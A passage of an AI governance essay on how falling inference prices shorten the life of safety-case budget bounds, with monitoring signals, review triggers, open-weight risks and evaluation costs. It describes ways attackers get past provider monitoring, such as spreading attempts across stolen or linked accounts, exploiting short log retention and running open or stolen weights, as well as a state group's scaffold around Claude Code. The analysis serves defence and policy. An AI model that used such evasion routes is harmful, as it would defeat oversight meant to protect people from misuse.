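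The headroom, h, is the tested budget divided by what the attacker can afford at release. If prices fall by a factor of f each year, the headroom lasts

log h / log f years.

A test that exactly matches the attacker's current budget has no headroom, so it stops being sufficient at the next price cut.

| Annual fall in price | Source of the estimate | Threefold headroom lasts | Tenfold headroom lasts |
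|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Median token price, 2023 to 2026 | 9.5 months | 20 months |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 8 months | 17 months |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 6 months | 12 months |
| 73-fold | Ruiloba Portilla | 3 months | 6 months |

The first row comes from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which found that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. That is a 60-fold fall in three years, without adjusting for improvements in the models.

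Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and competition. Their estimate accounts for newer models using more tokens, so it is more useful here than a token price. Ruiloba Portilla cites earlier estimates by the research group Epoch AI of annual declines from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold.

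These rates don't all apply to the same claim. The price of reaching a given score falls partly because new models replace old ones, and each new model needs its own safety case. The price of running an unchanged model falls only when hardware improves, the software running it becomes more efficient, or its provider decides to charge less, so it will usually fall more slowly. The tenfold rate is therefore a cautious choice for the example. At that rate, the threefold headroom runs out in just under six months, so the claim expires after five.

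Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running leading models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. This gives some protection against attackers with little money when a model is new, but the protection is temporary because prices then fall. On a set of science questions, they fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

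### What to watch after release

An expiry date covers only the changes the developer expected. Monitoring can show whether the budget bound has failed early, and much of the technology for it already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI while people use it and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google all meter the tokens in each request and link requests to an account.

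The developer in the example would need to follow five things:

- **Tokens and retries per task.** A provider sees separate requests, so it has to work out which ones belong to the same task. A single agent run can include hundreds.
- **Attempts per account.** This count should include accounts that appear to belong to the same person or group.
- **Cost per success.** Customer records rarely show whether an attack worked, so the developer has to repeat a fixed set of tests at current prices.
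- **New scaffolds.** Goemans, Altman and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards, code repositories and research papers. They cite a new way of combining answers that brought a small open model level with OpenAI's much more capable o3-mini.
- **The largest budgets in real use.** If customers regularly pay for runs of 500 million tokens, they probably find them worthwhile, and a test capped at 50 million is out of date.

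Public sources will miss some of the scaffolds attackers use. A Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025, and such a group has no reason to submit its work to a leaderboard. Providers also delete some records too soon. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, whereas the cyber template gives a moderately resourced state several months per operation. A provider could delete the text of requests on schedule but keep the counts for longer.

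Dangerous use may not stand out, since legitimate security firms also run long searches for software flaws. Goemans, Altman and colleagues doubt that the compute needed for misuse is unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice. They suggest combining signals, for example inspecting an account only when its compute use jumps and an automated classifier also finds suspicious content. A provider that relied on the classifier alone would have to inspect many more harmless users.

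The safety case should say in advance what will reopen it. For the example, the developer could commit to a review when any of these happens:

- The model's price falls far enough for $1,000 to buy 150 attempts.
- One account, or a group of linked accounts, makes 150 attempts on one target.
- More than one in 1,000 customer runs uses over 50 million tokens.
- A new scaffold raises the score on the fixed tests by five percentage points at the same budget.
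- The model breaks into any of the 60 test networks.

The first two triggers are set at half the bound because a new round of tests takes time. If prices fall tenfold a year, $1,000 will buy 150 attempts about two months after release, which leaves three months before the claim expires. In a review, the developer can test at a larger budget, restrict access or withdraw the claim. If there is a break-in at a test network, the developer should impose restrictions immediately, since the break-in is direct evidence against the claim.

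### Many accounts, open weights and stolen copies

A limit on each account restricts an attacker's total attempts only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success and the provider allows 100 attempts per account. One account then gives an attacker a 1% chance, but 50 accounts give 5,000 attempts and a 39% chance. Ansari lists such distributed queries among the threats to monitoring. Identity checks and shared payment details can expose some accounts with a common owner, but an attacker who buys stolen accounts gets past both.

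Ansari's ratings also assume a cooperative provider and a user of low to medium capability. Against a state that runs the model itself, Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate.

A provider's account limits, logs and price changes don't affect someone who has downloaded an open model or stolen a closed one. The stopping rule discussed earlier, under which a monitor ends a run after a failed try, doesn't apply to them either. A developer can write a new safety case for an open model, but can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

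The budget bound for an open model therefore has to allow for falling prices for as long as people might use the model. If prices fell tenfold each year, $1,000 after three years would buy what costs $1 million at release. If they fell fivefold each year, it would buy what costs $125,000 at release. A developer who uses an inability argument to justify releasing weights should test at roughly those budgets or explain why more compute wouldn't help.

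By contrast, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that greater reliance on inference makes open weights somewhat less important, because users have to pay for the compute themselves. This is true at release but becomes less true as compute gets cheaper.

### Budget declarations

*The Inference Gap* proposes that providers declare "the maximum per-call reasoning budget" that customers can set. Caparelli Piochi would have auditors check the declaration against signed technical specifications and detailed logs. Providers could adopt this soon because they already count reasoning tokens. Combined with tests at the declared maximum, the declaration would stop a company from testing a model at a low setting and selling it at a higher one.

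But a task can use far more tokens than the limit on a single call. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call to a model and up to 30 million tokens per run. Declaring the per-call limit would have been accurate, but the run's budget was almost 1,900 times as large.

A better declaration would also give the largest number of tokens per run, the number of runs an account can start each day, and the budget at which the developer tested for dangerous capabilities. Anyone could then see if, for example, customers can use 500 million tokens per run but the tests stopped at 50 million. For open models, only the tested budget would be of much use, because users set the other limits themselves.

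### The cost of large-budget tests

One objection is that few evaluators can afford all this. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, and estimates that running each one eight times would have cost about $320,000. Evaluators can cut benchmarks of fixed questions to a hundredth of their size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can cut agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 at best. Axios reported in July 2026 that rapidly rising compute costs were putting financial pressure on the people who test leading models.

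The developer in the example needs 60 networks and has to spend three times the attacker's $1,000 on each, for a total of $180,000. The token price doesn't affect this total, because at a higher price the attacker can make fewer attempts and the developer has fewer to match. Training a leading model costs $50 million to $100 million by the same article's estimate, so the test would add less than 0.4%. Irregular argues that spending on tests should be in proportion to the damage they might prevent, and by that standard $180,000 is cheap for a claim about industrial networks.

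Evaluators can also avoid unnecessary runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends repeated trials once an estimate is precise or stable enough. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the score estimates. The savings would be smaller for an inability claim, because the tool is designed to collect more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. A developer can still save money by running the easiest networks first, because if the model breaks into one of them, the claim has failed and the developer can skip the rest.

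The objection is much stronger for outside testers, because a university or a small institute can't spend $180,000 on every claim about every model. The developer could pay for the large runs and give outsiders the full records, so they can check the scoring and spend their own money on new scaffolds or harder networks.

The objection also holds for the richest attackers. For a state that can spend $10 million per operation, the same design would cost $1.8 billion. A developer could afford perhaps one or two runs at that scale, and even two failed runs would be compatible with a success rate as high as 78%.
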